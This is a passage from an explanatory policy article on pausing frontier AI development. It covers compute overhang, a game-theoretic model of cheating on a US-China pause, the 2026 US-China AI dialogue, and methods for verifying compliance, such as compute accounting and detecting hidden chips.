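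Pausing at today's level of AI differs from having reached that level later, because researchers can study today's models during the pause. On the same assumption, a one-year pause delays dangerous AI by six months. Researchers get an extra year to study today's models, but half a year less to study the more capable ones that follow.

The figure of one half is a guess, but Gan's equations give a similar result. In his scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research, so a company that pauses for a year can restart at twice its old speed. The table applies his equations to progress that would normally take 18 months.

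| Length of pause | Growth of computing power during the pause | Time to cover the stretch afterwards | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Normal | 11 months | 5 months |
| 1 year | Half the normal rate | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | None | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | Normal | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

After a two-year pause, people would have about a third of the usual time to react to each new level of AI. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because it would make progress faster once development resumed. Stockpiled training data and more efficient methods would speed it up further.

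Whether a pause slows the growth of computing power depends mostly on its length. Companies buy chips because they expect better models to earn more. A six-week delay like Anthropic's changes few chip orders. If everyone expects a one-year pause to end on schedule, companies might even buy more chips to restart ahead of their rivals. A pause with no end date would make new data centres a worse investment. Most data centres already under construction would still open, though, and customers would still pay to use existing models.

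An overhang is dangerous only if companies are free to use all of it at once. A company that has paused for a year can keep to its original schedule with a much smaller share of its computing power, as in Gan's safety-first plan. A government could therefore cap the share that goes to capability research, though the cap would be hard to maintain if a rival country had no similar limit.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

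President Trump objects that slowing down would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September. TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, which may explain some of the hostility. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. These remarks criticize American motives but leave open whether China would slow down if the United States did.

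Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold talks. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected them to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe a channel for reporting AI incidents and an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither passage mentions a limit on development.

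On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

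The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not expose a secret training run, because each government decides what to report. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways to verify restraint, which would be a step towards a joint slowdown.

### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each may be tempted to cheat. Gan models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, a joint pause 2.5 and successful cheating 3.2. A cheat whose rival finds out in time ends up in a race. Cheating therefore stops paying once inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it:

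0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Inspectors must catch a cheating follower before it overtakes the leader. If the follower cheats from the start of the pause, overtaking takes 12 months. Because both countries' computing power keeps growing, it would take 8.6 months if the follower began cheating after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. Inspections must therefore become more intensive and expensive as the pause continues. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months they cost more than the agreement is worth.

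| Change to the main example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months, nearly the whole of a planned three-year pause |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
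| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The agreement he models would also leave a lot of danger. At the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much inspection, which is over three times the amount the two countries would accept.

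The threat to restart must also be believable. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting, and the rival knows this. When Gan sets that risk at 80%, as his scenario does, the agreement can't work for the first six months, until safety research has made a race less deadly. It fails again after 10.4 months.

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a US-China deal that includes a five-year pause postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's model, such a pause would need cheaper inspections or some other way to keep the window from shrinking so fast. Capping the number of chips would remove the cause of the shrinking, since cheating gets faster only because computing power grows. It would also prevent much of the overhang.

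### Can inspectors find a secret training run?

If an agreement covered every country able to build frontier AI, no rival would be left to carry on, and money and talent could not move to a less careful developer. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by slowing down on its own, and that an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But for such an agreement to work, countries must be able to check one another's compliance.

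*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes verifying compliance by accounting for computing power. A country would declare its large AI clusters and their uses, and inspectors would check that permitted work accounts for all of the clusters' computing power. Tracking electricity or algorithms instead would be more intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding the chips as a separate problem from showing that known chips are not running a large training job.

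Hidden chips are the most obvious weakness, and efficiency gains make them more dangerous over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated for language models, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 550 in five, which would be much easier to hide. A pause would probably slow these gains, especially if it restricted research on efficiency, but inspectors would have to detect that research too.

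Inspections can also reveal secrets that a country considers vital to its security, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that arms control would be very unstable around the arrival of superintelligence because "breakout", a sudden dash ahead by one side, would be too easy. Gan's results support his argument when the rivals are nearly equal and inspections are expensive. If inspections cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin, even if the follower had as much computing power as the leader.

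Governments have the most to gain from developing verification technology before they need it. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement would need more robust hardware than American rules would, such as devices that monitor network traffic between chips, because governments can tamper with equipment in their own data centres in ways a company probably wouldn't. It warns that if this technology isn't ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to prove that it had stopped AI development.
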